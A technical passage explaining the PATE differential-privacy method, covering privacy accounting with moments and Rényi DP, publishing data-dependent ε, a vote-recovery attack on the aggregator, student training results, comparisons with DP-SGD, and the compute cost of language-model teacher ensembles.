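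A few close votes can therefore use up most of the privacy budget. Papernot and colleagues report ε = 2.04 for 100 answers on MNIST. By the conversion formula, the total at moment order 8 must have been at least 2.04 × 8 − 11.5, or 4.8. Thirteen near ties would account for nearly all of that, while a hundred votes as clear as the one above would total 0.25.

The next table compares the two ways of computing the privacy loss in the 2016 experiments. Diabetes is a set of hospital records used to predict whether patients will be readmitted within 30 days. The figures that ignore the votes come from the composition formula above.

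| Dataset | Answers | δ | ε ignoring the votes | ε computed from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 5.80 | 2.04 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 25.2 | 8.03 |
| SVHN | 500 | 10⁻⁶ | 16.8 | 5.04 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 26.6 | 8.19 |
| Adult | 500 | 10⁻⁵ | 15.7 | 2.66 |
| Diabetes | 500 | 10⁻⁵ | 15.7 | 1.44 |

The Diabetes result is the lowest ε this calculation could give. Papernot and colleagues computed moments only up to order 8, so at δ = 10⁻⁵ the conversion from moments to ε alone contributes ln(100,000)/8 = 1.44, even if the votes added no privacy loss. The teachers must have agreed almost completely, and higher orders would have produced a smaller ε.

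### Rényi differential privacy and GNMax

Gaussian noise needs a different analysis because it has no equivalent of the factor e^(2γ). Far out in the tail of a bell curve, shifting the curve by one vote can change a probability by any factor, although such outcomes are extremely rare. Rényi differential privacy (RDP) handles this well. A procedure M satisfies (α, r)-RDP if, for all neighbouring datasets,

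1/(α − 1) · ln E[ (Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o])^(α−1) ] ≤ r,

where the average is over outputs o of M(D). This is the accountant's K(α − 1) divided by α − 1, so the two methods keep track of the same quantity on different scales. At a fixed order α, the losses of successive answers add up. The total R converts to

ε = R + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1),

and the data holder can choose the order that makes ε smallest.

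Releasing one count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has a Rényi privacy loss of α/(2σ²) at order α when the count can change by one. A changed vote affects two counts, so a GNMax answer satisfies (α, α/σ²)-RDP. This bound does not depend on the number of labels, because releasing only the winner reveals no more than releasing all the noisy counts. Rinberg and colleagues proved that their wider family of noise shapes has the same property.

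Papernot and colleagues (2018) then derive a bound that depends on the votes. Their Theorem 6 uses the worst-case guarantees at two higher orders. One limits how much more likely the unexpected labels could become on a neighbouring dataset, and the other limits how much information those labels carry when they appear. The LNMax proof used e^(2γ) for both limits. The resulting bound approaches zero as q does. For GNMax, the best two orders are σ·√(ln(1/q)) and σ·√(ln(1/q)) + 1.

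With σ = 40 and order 14, the values used for MNIST, a query with 205 votes for one label and 5 for each rival has a probability of at most q = 0.0018 of returning a rival label. Theorem 6 then gives a privacy loss of about 0.0008, compared with 14/1600 = 0.00875 when the votes are ignored. For a vote of 130 to 120, Theorem 6 gives about 0.043, which is larger than the bound that ignores the votes, so the aggregator uses 0.00875.

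In some of the 2018 results, the teachers' votes affect the computed privacy loss less than one would expect from the headline figures. The next table applies the worst-case RDP formula to the published settings, assuming the aggregator was set in advance to stop after the stated number of answers.

| Confident-GNMax run | Answers | ε ignoring the votes | ε computed from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
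| MNIST | 286 | 3.2 | 1.97 |
| SVHN | 3,098 | 12.3, plus the cost of the checks | 4.96 |
| Glyph | 10,762 | 10.1 | 2.03 |

On MNIST, RDP and Gaussian noise bring the loss down to 3.2, and accounting for the teachers' actual votes reduces it by a little over a third. On Glyph, accounting for the votes reduces the loss by four fifths. The loss also depends on the assumption about stopping. The student submitted 640 inputs on MNIST, and the worst-case ε would have been 4.8 if the aggregator could have answered all of them.

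### What the confidence check costs

Each check in Confident-GNMax, including one that ends in a refusal, adds at most α/(2σ₁²) to the privacy loss, because the check uses only the highest vote count, which one teacher can change by at most one. With σ₁ = 150 and order α = 14, this bound is 0.00031, about 1/28 of the worst-case privacy loss from an answer.

The check reduces the privacy loss from close votes but increases it for clear ones. With the MNIST threshold of 200, a vote of 130 to 120 passes about 32% of the time, so its average privacy loss falls from 0.00875 to 0.0031. A vote in which the leader has 205 votes passes only 51% of the time, so the aggregator makes about two checks per answer, which raises the privacy loss of each answer from about 0.0008 to 0.0014. If almost all the student's queries produced clear votes, the data holder would do better to leave out the check.

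For the 640 MNIST inputs, the checks accounted for at most 0.20 of the total RDP loss of 1.18. Their share was larger in the interactive Glyph experiments, at a third to a half of the privacy budget according to Papernot and colleagues.

### Publishing ε without revealing the votes

An ε computed from the votes depends on the private data. An attacker who knows how every teacher but one voted on every query can calculate ε for each way the last teacher might have voted, compare the results with the published figure, and work out some or all of that teacher's votes. The 2016 paper acknowledges that its ε should not be revealed, but it reports the exact values, without added noise. Papernot and colleagues estimated that the noise needed would have a scale below 0.5 for MNIST and below 1.0 for SVHN.

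The noise added to a figure usually has to match its global sensitivity, the most that one record can change it on any dataset. Changing one record may alter one teacher's vote on every query, so the changes to the total privacy loss could add up over hundreds of queries. The possible change is much smaller on a dataset where the teachers mostly agree. But this smaller amount, the local sensitivity, depends on the data, so the size of noise matched to it could reveal information about the data.

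In 2007, Kobbi Nissim and colleagues proposed smooth sensitivity as a way around this. It considers the actual dataset D and every dataset within d changes of it, and gives less weight to those further away:

SS(D) = max over d ≥ 0 of e^(−βd) · (largest local sensitivity within d changes of D).

The smooth sensitivity (SS) changes by at most a factor of e^β between neighbouring datasets, so the scale of the noise leaks only a little information, which the privacy analysis can include.

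To find SS for PATE, the 2018 algorithm calculates how much one more changed vote could alter the charge for each query if d teachers had already voted differently. For a clear vote, the worst case is that all d teachers switch from the leader to the runner-up. For each d, the algorithm adds up these amounts over all queries and multiplies the sum by e^(−βd), then takes the largest result. When most votes are clear, the charges become sensitive to one more vote only when d is large, and e^(−βd) then makes the contribution small.

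In the MNIST run, the RDP loss of 1.18 at order 14 corresponds to ε = 2.00. (That conversion divides ln(1/δ) by 14. The paper's own theorem requires dividing by 13, which gives 2.07.) Publishing the figure costs another 0.52 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.385. The 2018 paper lists the results for all the runs:

| Run | ε before | ε including the cost of publishing it | Standard deviation of the noise |
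|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.00 | 2.52 | 0.385 |
| SVHN | 4.96 | 5.45 | 0.350 |
| Adult | 1.68 | 2.09 | 0.263 |
| Glyph, Confident-GNMax | 2.07 | 2.29 | 0.152 |
| Glyph, interactive | 0.837 | 1.00 | 0.081 |

Papernot and colleagues describe the overhead as less than 50% of the original estimate. The fixed part is between 10% and 26%, and adding one standard deviation of noise brings the overhead for MNIST to 45%. With two standard deviations, ε for MNIST would reach 3.29, slightly worse than the 3.2 obtained by ignoring the votes. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Papernot and colleagues chose some settings with access to the private data. For real use, they suggest rules of thumb such as setting β to 0.4 divided by the RDP order. The data holder cannot publish the standard deviation without a further privacy analysis, so readers of the noisy ε do not know how far off it might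 be.

### What a data-dependent guarantee promises

Adding noise to the published ε limits what that number reveals about the data, but it does not strengthen the privacy guarantee for the student. *Generalized PTR* (Redberg, Zhu and Wang, 2023) explains the difference by defining data-dependent privacy for a single dataset X. A procedure has a privacy loss of ε(X) if replacing X with any neighbouring dataset changes the probability of every outcome by at most a factor of e^(ε(X)) in either direction, up to an additive δ.

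This protects the people whose records are in X, because the released student would have been nearly as likely to come out the same if any one of them had given different data. But the protection applies only to that dataset. If the hospital trains new teachers next year and they agree less, the same procedure with the same settings may have a much larger loss. An ordinary ε holds for every possible dataset, so the data holder can state it before collecting any records. Redberg and colleagues point out that even when a procedure's data-dependent loss is small, its only formal guarantee is its worst-case ε. For the MNIST run above, that ε is 3.2 with a limit of 286 answers or 4.8 without one, rather than 2.0. The noisy published value can also be smaller than the true loss.

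A privacy budget based on the votes does not solve the problem, because the moment when training stops then depends on the private votes too. *PATE-TabTransGAN* (2026) describes a generator of artificial tables that uses GNMax and stops training when the computed ε reaches a target. Its stated guarantee is the ε at that point, but one changed record could make training stop a step earlier or later. A limit based on the worst-case privacy loss avoids this, because that loss depends only on the settings and the number of answers the aggregator has already given.

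### Turning it into an ordinary guarantee

Redberg and colleagues offer a way to keep some of the saving and still obtain ordinary differential privacy. It extends an older method called propose-test-release, in which the data holder proposes a limit, privately tests whether the data satisfies it, and releases the result only if the test succeeds. Their version for PATE works as follows:

1. The data holder sets a budget ε′ in advance, collects the noisy labels and keeps them secret.
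2. The data holder computes the loss from the votes, along with its smooth sensitivity.
3. The data holder adds noise to both and raises the result enough to make it an upper limit on the true loss, except with a small probability.
4. If this upper limit, converted to ε, is within ε′, the data holder trains the student on the labels and releases it. Otherwise the data holder releases nothing.

The complete procedure is (ε′ + ε̂, δ)-differentially private, where ε̂ is the privacy loss from the test. If the true loss is within ε′, releasing the student stays within the budget. If the true loss is higher, the procedure releases the student only when noise has made the estimated upper limit on the loss too low, and δ accounts for that small probability. Since this reasoning holds for every dataset, the result is an ordinary differential privacy guarantee.

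Redberg and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 400 teachers and 200 public inputs. On inputs where the teachers agreed strongly, the total loss was between the worst-case bound and the data-dependent value without noise. On inputs where they agreed weakly, the method still helped when the noise on the votes was small, but the worst-case bound was better with more noise.

The main practical risk is that the test fails after the data holder has trained hundreds of teachers, leaving no student to release. Setting ε′ higher makes failure less likely but weakens the guarantee. The data holder can also try several settings and keep the best result, but the total ε is then roughly three times that of one attempt. I expect many data holders to prefer the worst-case bound when it is tolerable. SeqPATE, a later version of PATE for generating text, uses that bound and ignores the votes in its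 accounting.

Better worst-case bounds would make that choice easier. *On the Privacy of Selection Mechanisms with Gaussian Noise* (Lebensold, Precup and Balle, 2024) gives guarantees with δ = 0 for choosing the largest of several noisy values, provided the values are bounded before the noise is added. Vote counts meet this condition because they lie between zero and the number of teachers. The new bounds were tighter when the privacy requirement was strict and there was little data. The paper also analyses noisy threshold checks, for which the guarantee depends on the check's outcome but not on the hidden votes.

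### Recovering the votes from repeated answers

The aggregator keeps the vote counts secret, but someone who can ask the same question many times can estimate them. The teachers vote the same way each time while the aggregator draws new noise, so the frequency of each answer depends on the hidden counts. Suppose there are two labels and σ = 40. If the aggregator returns the less common label 7.9% of the time, the gap between the two counts must be 80 votes, and with 250 teachers the split must be 165 to 85. After a thousand repetitions, the estimate of the gap would typically be within about three votes of the true value.

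Wang, Schuster and colleagues (*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, 2022) developed this into an attack that works for any number of labels. The attacker records how often each label appears, then uses gradient descent to find vote counts that would produce the same frequencies. Only the differences between counts affect the answers, so the attacker then shifts all the counts by the same amount to make them add up to the number of teachers.

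They tested the attack on the published votes of the 250-teacher ensembles, using 15 inputs from each dataset and σ = 40. The attacker stopped at the privacy budgets from the 2018 paper, 1.97 for MNIST and 4.96 for SVHN. On average, the attack misplaced 11% of the votes on MNIST and 5% on SVHN. The SVHN test was easier than it sounds, because the teachers had been unanimous on five of the 15 inputs and nearly unanimous on several others.

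More noise often made the attack more accurate. When σ is small, the leading label wins almost every time, so the attacker learns little about how the other votes were divided. Raising σ from 40 to 100 lets the other labels win often enough for the attacker to measure their frequencies. At σ = 400 the error had begun to rise again, because enough noise makes every label equally likely whatever the votes. In many cases the extra noise reduced both the attacker's error and the computed privacy loss, so a stricter privacy budget is not a reliable defence.

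None of this violates differential privacy. The guarantee limits what the answers reveal about a record in the teachers' training data, and the privacy accounting already includes every repetition. Within the privacy budget, an attacker can estimate the overall split of votes but cannot reliably tell whether one teacher voted differently. The split mainly reveals information about the input, which PATE is not designed to protect.

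The input may nevertheless describe a real person. Wang and colleagues trained 250 teachers on the Adult census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, after removing the columns that showed education. People with doctorates made up about 1% of the data, and the teachers disagreed more often about them, probably because each teacher's training data included few of them. The attacker guessed that a person had a doctorate whenever fewer than 75% of the teachers agreed. On a test set with equal numbers of people with and without doctorates, 75% of those guesses were correct.

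The same rule would be far less precise in the general population. Its 75% precision on a balanced set means that it flags people with doctorates three times as often as others. If only 1% of people have doctorates, about 3% of those flagged would have one. That is too low to identify anyone with confidence, but the experiment shows that votes on one question can reveal something about another. A more sensitive trait that affected the teachers' agreement more strongly would be a greater concern.

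The attack also requires direct access to the ensemble, since queries to the released student never reach the aggregator. If users can query the teachers, the operator can store each answer and return it when the same question is repeated, though an attacker may get around this by changing the input slightly. Storing answers is impossible in systems that encrypt the questions so that the operator cannot read them. A query limit low enough to stop the attack would inconvenience ordinary users, who may need thousands of labels to train their own student.

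Wang (2024), in a thesis also titled *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, found that the attack becomes much more powerful as the attacker controls more of the teachers. Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Private Prediction*, attacked PATE and three related systems to measure how much they leak about their training data. Systems that were easier to poison with malicious data leaked much more, and attackers who could not choose the queries learned much less than those who could. They also found that the privacy analysis of such systems can still be improved, so the true loss may be smaller than the calculated loss.

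## Training the student and checking what it has lost

### Why the teachers stop answering

If a data holder let users query the teachers directly, every answer would add to the privacy loss for as long as the service ran. With GNMax noise of σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the worst-case formula gives an ε of about 6 for 1,000 answers, 23 for 10,000 and 116 for 100,000. Clear votes add less than the worst case, but the total keeps growing. Adding more noise would slow the growth but make the answers worse.

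Training a student caps the privacy loss, ε, because the teachers answer only a fixed number of questions and later use of the student adds nothing to it. The data holder can also run one model instead of 250.

The student has to learn the task from a few hundred or a few thousand noisy labels, so its accuracy depends heavily on how much it can also learn from unlabelled inputs.

### Where the public inputs come from

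The privacy guarantee does not cover the inputs that the teachers label, so these must contain nothing sensitive. Papernot and colleagues considered this a mild requirement, since public collections of text, images and even medical data exist. In *DP-SGD vs PATE*, Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021) point to cases where this requirement rules out PATE, such as a medical task for which no hospital has released any patient notes.

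The published experiments used nearly ideal public inputs. In 2016 the MNIST student trained on 9,000 images from the dataset's own test set, and in 2018 Papernot and colleagues used half of each test set in the same way. Wei and colleagues used 90% of theirs. These images came from the same source as the private ones, with the same cropping and the same mix of digits. A hospital that wants to protect its scans is unlikely to have thousands of similar scans that it can treat as public.

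*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) describes the same difficulty with models that are pretrained on public data and then trained privately. Public data that closely resembles the private data should give better results, but it is also less certain to be harmless. None of the PATE tests just described measured how much accuracy falls when the public images come from a different source.

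### Learning more from each label

Papernot and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the number of questions. One was distillation, in which the student learns from the full distribution of the teachers' answers instead of only the winning label. With 50 SVHN teachers and no noise, this made the student slightly more accurate, but not by enough to justify the privacy loss from revealing much more about each vote.

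They also tried active learning, which chooses the most useful inputs to label. Networks trained to detect whether two images showed the same digit did not generalise well. A set of ten classifiers, one for each digit, picked out confusing images and improved the student's accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The simplest version worked best. The student classified every unlabelled image, and the teachers labelled those it was least confident about. This added 4 to 10 points for the same number of questions. However, images that confuse the student may also divide the teachers, and divided votes use more of the privacy budget.

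Semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled inputs together, did better than any of these. The 2016 student used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of models trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into fake images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Tim Salimans and colleagues had adapted this for classification in 2016 by giving the discriminator one output for each real class and an extra one for fakes. On MNIST it has eleven outputs, and its training has three goals:

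- put each labelled image in its correct class;
- put each unlabelled image in any of the ten digit classes;
- put each generated image in the eleventh class.

The discriminator becomes the student. It learns from the thousands of unlabelled images what digits look like and how they fall into groups, so it needs only a few labels to name the groups. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that no formal theory explained why this worked so well. They also warn that it may work less well on tasks, such as those using medical data, whose categories are less visually distinct than digits, which people designed to be easy to tell apart.

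GANs helped less on Glyph, the collection of 150 printed symbols, where Papernot and colleagues used virtual adversarial training. For each image, the algorithm finds the tiny change that would most alter the student's prediction, then trains the student to give the same prediction with and without that change. This training needs no labels, and it pushes the boundaries between classes away from real images, into the empty space between groups of images.

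### The 2016 and 2018 results

The table compares the students' accuracy with that of a model trained on all the private data without privacy protection. The values of ε are based on the teachers' actual votes, so they are lower than the worst-case figures. They also leave out the privacy loss from publishing the values themselves.

| Dataset | Aggregator | Queries answered | ε | Student accuracy | Non-private baseline |
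|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LNMax | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | LNMax | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Confident-GNMax | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | LNMax | 500 | 5.04 | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | LNMax | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Confident-GNMax | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Adult | LNMax | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Adult | Confident-GNMax | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
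| Glyph | LNMax | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Confident-GNMax | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Interactive-GNMax, two rounds | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

The first MNIST student was more accurate than the labels it was trained on. The noisy vote was right about 93% of the time, so around seven of the 100 labels were probably wrong, yet the student reached 98% accuracy. The unlabelled images seem to have helped it overcome isolated labelling mistakes. The SVHN student also outperformed its labels when it had 1,000 of them. With 500, apparently too few for that task, its accuracy was 82.7%, below the vote's 87.8%.

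The 2016 MNIST figures are less precise than they look, because Papernot and colleagues tested the student on only the 1,000 images left after choosing its public inputs. The difference between 98.0% and 98.1% is a single image, and a student that scores 98% on a sample that small could plausibly have a true accuracy from 97% to 99%.

At the time, these results compared well with the alternatives. The best earlier DP-SGD model had reached 97% on MNIST at ε = 8. A method for training on SVHN had reached about 92%, but its ε was above 2 for each of 300,000 weights, or more than 600,000 in total, which is too high to give meaningful privacy. The MNIST comparison favoured PATE because its ε depended on the votes, while DP-SGD's held for any dataset, and because PATE's student had thousands of extra unlabelled images. However, PATE's ε was still lower in the worst-case calculation, at 5.8.

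When predicting readmissions on the Diabetes dataset, the 2016 student learned from 500 labels and reached 93.94% accuracy, slightly above the 93.81% of a model trained on all 34,104 records. A student with so few labels would be unlikely to match the full model unless the task was very easy or nearly all the correct answers were the same, so the result may be less encouraging for medical data than it looks. The teachers' near-unanimous votes fit either explanation. Papernot and colleagues describe the data as balanced between the two outcomes, but they report only overall accuracy. Separate figures for each outcome would have shown which explanation was right.

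The 2018 paper gives conflicting results for Glyph. The figures above come from its results table, but its text lists an accuracy of 73.5% at ε = 1.02 for Confident-GNMax and 10,422 answers for the interactive run. The version published at the ICLR conference has the same conflict. The table is more believable on the privacy loss, because the paper's appendix lists 2.07 for the same run. The paper doesn't explain why the two counts for the interactive run differ, but the larger one may include cases in which the aggregator returned the student's own prediction without a new label from the teachers.

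The Glyph student stayed well below the non-private model by either set of figures, and more answers would have helped only a little. Papernot and colleagues found that a model trained on 200,000 answers reached only 77%, which they blame on the uneven frequency of the symbols and the many wrong labels in the private data. They also found that, for the same number of labels, students trained on labels produced with privacy protection almost always did better than students trained on labels produced without it, because the confidence check filters out many wrong labels.

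### Later comparisons with noisy gradient training

Uniyal and colleagues tested whether PATE or DP-SGD does more harm to groups with few examples. They cut the number of eights in the MNIST training data to 500, with 5,000 of every other digit, and trained both methods at ε = 0.5, 5 and 15. At the same ε, PATE with 50 teachers was at least about twice as accurate on the eights as DP-SGD. They attribute this to DP-SGD adding noise at every update, which obscures the weak signal from a rare group, while PATE's teachers train without noise.

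The second test is hard to interpret. It used a version of SVHN with 2,500 eights, half as many as each of the other digits, and both methods recognised fewer than 5% of the eights. Random guessing would get 10%, and 2,500 examples ought to be enough to learn something, so rarity alone is a poor explanation.

PATE's advantage also depended on the number of teachers. Ten gave the best results, and accuracy on the eights fell almost to zero with 250 teachers on MNIST and 100 on SVHN. With 500 eights divided among 250 teachers, each teacher gets only two. But ten teachers are too few to produce a clear result under the noise that PATE normally uses. The data holder cannot fix this by changing the settings, and may have to collect more data from the rare group.

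Wei and colleagues compared PATE with DP-SGD and ten other methods in 2023, and PATE did worse than plain DP-SGD in most settings. With a small network on MNIST at ε = 4, DP-SGD reached about 92.5% and PATE about 67%. On CIFAR-10, the photographs of animals and vehicles, DP-SGD reached 61% at ε = 100 and PATE 17%. (The paper's main table calls its figures "utility loss" relative to a non-private model, but they agree with the accuracies elsewhere in the paper only if they are plain error rates.)

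The MNIST result reflects this version of PATE more than the method itself. Even at ε = 100, ResNet, the best-known of its networks, reached only 93%, while the 2016 student had reached 98% at an ε of about 2. Wei and colleagues fixed the noise in advance to meet a chosen ε, so they could not use the confidence check and probably could not benefit from clear votes either. Where a method's original paper did not specify a training setting, they used the one that worked best for DP-SGD. The poor CIFAR-10 result is easier to believe, since Zhu and colleagues argue that splitting labelled image data into many parts makes accuracy much worse.

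PATE held up well against the same study's membership inference attacks, which scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on CIFAR-10, hardly better than guessing. This is weak evidence that PATE protects privacy, because a model that has learned almost nothing about the task has little to leak. The attacks also did poorly against DP-SGD, scoring at most 0.53 even at ε = 1,000.

### How far to trust a reported gain

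Bao and Bindschaedler repeated the experiments behind 11 recent improvements to DP-SGD for images. Their results were consistent with all 11 papers, but only seven of the improvements held up fully on other datasets or networks. One paper recommended fine-tuning just the first and last layers of a network. With a different network and more datasets, this did no better than fine-tuning only the last layer, and sometimes did worse. Another technique raised accuracy by about one point by itself but lowered it when combined with a different improvement. The papers whose claims weakened tended to use few tasks, report a single run or not test each component separately.

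Randomness makes these problems worse in private training. Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with 500 random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. At ε = 4, accuracy ranged from 57.9% to 63.5%. They then simulated a dishonest researcher who runs one method ten times, presents the best three runs as a new method and compares them with three ordinary runs. By a common rule of thumb, a difference between averages counts if it is larger than the spread of the runs. Under this rule, the "new" method won in 402 of 1,000 trials at ε = 0.5 and in 345 without privacy protection. A paired t-test, a standard statistical check, reduced these false wins to 191 and 141.

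They did not test PATE, so we cannot tell from the study which of PATE's gains would survive. But the main tables of the 2016 and 2018 papers give only one accuracy for each setting, with no measure of spread, even though the split, the votes and the student's training all involve randomness. Later results differ on how much this randomness matters. Uniyal and colleagues found that PATE varied less than DP-SGD over five runs, but in the MNIST test by Wei and colleagues, PATE's accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points.

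The study also provides a newer benchmark for DP-SGD on MNIST. Over 500 runs, its average accuracy was 96.8% at ε = 1 and 98.27% at ε = 4, with individual runs at ε = 4 between 96.6% and 98.7%. All three of PATE's MNIST results fall inside that range. PATE's best student, at 98.5%, has a worst-case ε of 3.2 if the number of answers is fixed in advance. PATE's clear 2016 lead on MNIST has therefore nearly disappeared, and DP-SGD caught up without using public images.

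### Signs of trouble

To find where accuracy was lost, the data holder can compare the accuracy of a single model trained on all the private data, the noisy vote, and the student. If the vote is far less accurate than the single model, the teachers have too little data or the noise is too strong. If the student is far less accurate than the vote, as on SVHN with 500 labels, it needs more labels or better public inputs. Accuracy figures measured on private records reveal a little about those records, so the data holder should keep the figures secret or include them in the privacy accounting.

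Teachers often agree less on public inputs that differ from the private data. The data holder can estimate their agreement from the share of questions that pass the confidence check. This adds no privacy loss, because the accounting already covers every pass and refusal. In the 2018 MNIST run, 286 of 640 questions passed. With a threshold of 200 and noise of σ₁ = 150, that suggests a typical leading vote of roughly 180 out of 250. A much lower estimate would be a warning that the public inputs may not match the private data. Even when the estimate is high, teachers may be agreeing on wrong answers to unfamiliar inputs. Having people label a small sample of the public inputs would expose such errors, also without adding privacy loss.

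The confidence check can remove most of a rare class. Suppose 4,500 of 5,000 teachers agree on a common symbol but only 2,000 agree on a rare one. Papernot and colleagues tested a moderate threshold of 3,500 and a strict one of 5,000, both with σ₁ = 1,500. The table applies the check's formula to 100 inputs of each kind.

| | Common symbol, 4,500 votes | Rare symbol, 2,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the moderate check | 75 | 16 |
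| Pass the strict check | 37 | 2 |

The stricter check lowers the privacy loss of the answers but leaves the student almost no examples of the rare symbol. The student's overall accuracy would hardly fall, because missing a class that makes up 1% of the test set lowers it by at most one percentage point. The data holder should count the answers for each class and measure the student's accuracy on each class separately.

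Tuning on the private data is harder for outsiders to detect, and neither the 2018 paper nor Wei and colleagues counted it in their ε. The data holder can train fifty students on the same noisy labels and pick the best one using public test data without adding to the privacy loss, because neither step uses the private records again. Picking the best one by its accuracy on private records does add to the loss, and so does repeating the vote with new noise until the labels look good.

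Bao and Bindschaedler point out that fixing the random seed, a normal way to make an experiment repeatable, breaks the privacy guarantee if an attacker can learn or reproduce the seed. In PATE, anyone who knew the seed could regenerate the noise added to every vote, and the published answers would be no better protected than if no noise had been added.

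## What many teachers cost when each is a language model

The teachers described so far were small image networks and simple classifiers, so training hundreds or thousands of them was practical. Language models are much larger. In *How to DP-fy ML*, Ponomareva and colleagues call PATE "prohibitively expensive" for models that take days to train. They note that the 2016 experiments needed 250 teachers, that each teacher has its own settings to tune, and that more teachers leave less data for each. They don't estimate the cost. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) also says PATE requires a lot of computation because it has many teachers.

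Each of 250 teachers trains on only 1/250 of the data, so training one should take much less time than training a single model on all of it. If the single model takes a week, training the teachers would take almost five years in total only if each of them also took a week.

### Training

A common rule of thumb for the cost of training a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × P × D × E,

where P is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training data and E is the number of passes over it. An operation is one addition or multiplication. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out the gradient. The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which becomes important for long texts.

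If the data holder divides the data among n teachers and each makes E passes over its own part, training one teacher takes 6 × P × (D/n) × E operations. Training all n takes 6 × P × D × E, the same as training one model on all the data for E passes, so under this rule the number of teachers doesn't affect the total training compute.

Total training compute grows in proportion to the number of teachers when each one trains for a fixed number of steps, however little data it has. In the Glyph experiments, Papernot and colleagues trained each network for 40,000 steps of 100 images. For 5,000 teachers, the total is 20 billion images, or about 308 passes over the dataset of 65 million. On the same schedule, 100 teachers would have made about six passes.

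Teachers with little data may well need extra passes, because each pass updates their weights only a few times. A teacher with 475 sentences, in batches of 32, gets 15 updates per pass. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) fine-tuned ensembles of up to 64 GPT-2 models for 10 passes, ensembles of 80 for 15 and ensembles of 100 for 20. Going from 64 models to 100 doubled the total training computation. The larger ensembles did better, but because they also trained for more passes, the test cannot separate the effect of more models from the effect of longer training.

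Training teachers on overlapping parts of the data also takes more compute. *An Ensemble Teacher-Student Learning Approach with Poisson Sub-sampling* (2022), on speech recognition, proposes overlapping samples because separate parts limit how well each teacher can perform. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) trained 128 versions of GPT-2, each on half of the records. Each version made two passes over its half, so the ensemble made the equivalent of 128 passes over the full dataset. Their system uses PAC privacy, a different privacy definition, under which the noise depends on how much the output varies across the possible training sets. In PATE, that much overlap would also ruin the privacy guarantee, because one record could change 64 votes.

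In *SeqPATE* (2022), published the year before *How to DP-fy ML*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues trained 2,000 language-model teachers on a single GPU. They trained the teachers, all copies of GPT-2 small (124 million weights), one after another. Training all 2,000 took one or two days on 950,000 sentences from airline customer-service conversations, and two or three days on 1.72 million sentences from the European Parliament. That is between about 40 seconds and a little over two minutes per teacher, on average.

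Tian and colleagues say the total is roughly the time needed to train one GPT-2 on all the data, as the rule predicts. Training the student added at most half an hour. The versions of DP-SGD they used for comparison took one or two days, so the 2,000 teachers were not much slower.

These models were small, and Tian and colleagues cut every sentence off at 40 tokens. A model with 7 billion weights is 56 times as large, so three days of computing would become about 170 on the same GPU, if the model fitted in its memory. But training a single model of that size on the same data would take about as long. The teachers don't need to exchange information during training, so the data holder can spread them over as many GPUs as are available.

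### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens of private text, making three passes over the text. It uses 250 teachers, which label 10 million tokens of public text. The figures in the table are for a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is reasonable for a good data-centre GPU in steady use.

| Task | Operations | Hours on one GPU |
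|---|---|---|
| Train one model on all the private text | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9 |
| Train 250 teachers, each on its own part | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9 |
| Train 250 teachers, each for as many steps as the single model | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 2,190 |
| Have all 250 teachers label the public text | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 24 |
| Train the student on the labelled text | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |

A teacher that makes three passes over its data trains for about two minutes. If the company gives every teacher the single model's schedule, training the same ensemble takes three months. Real runs would take longer than the table shows, because GPUs are less efficient on many short jobs than on one long one. Even so, the choice of schedule affects the cost far more than the number of teachers does.

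### Storing the teachers

A weight stored at 16 bits takes two bytes, so a complete copy of the 7-billion-weight model takes 14 GB, and two thousand copies take 28 TB. They would fit on a few hard disks, but they need far more memory than any single GPU has.

Adapters avoid most of this memory use. If each teacher is an adapter with 20 million weights, 2,000 of them take 80 GB, plus 14 GB for the one base model they share. Flemings and colleagues used much smaller adapters, with about 136,000 weights each (0.11% as many as GPT-2), and fitted all 80 on one GPU with the base model. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani used 128 adapters with about 600,000 weights each, which together were still smaller than the base model.

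The base must stay frozen while the adapters train. If training on private text changed any weights the teachers share, one record could influence every teacher, and the privacy analysis would no longer hold.

To avoid storing the teachers, Tian and colleagues ran each one on the public text after training it, saved at most 200 token probabilities for each position, and deleted the model. The saved probabilities took 8 to 16 GB in total, while 2,000 complete copies of GPT-2 small would take about 500 GB at 16 bits per parameter. At four bytes per probability, 8 to 16 GB is enough for 5,000 to 10,000 positions per teacher.

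The disadvantage is that the data holder has to choose the public text before deleting the teachers. If the student turns out to need different examples, the data holder must retrain the whole ensemble. The saved outputs also contain no noise, so the data holder has to keep them as secret as the teachers.

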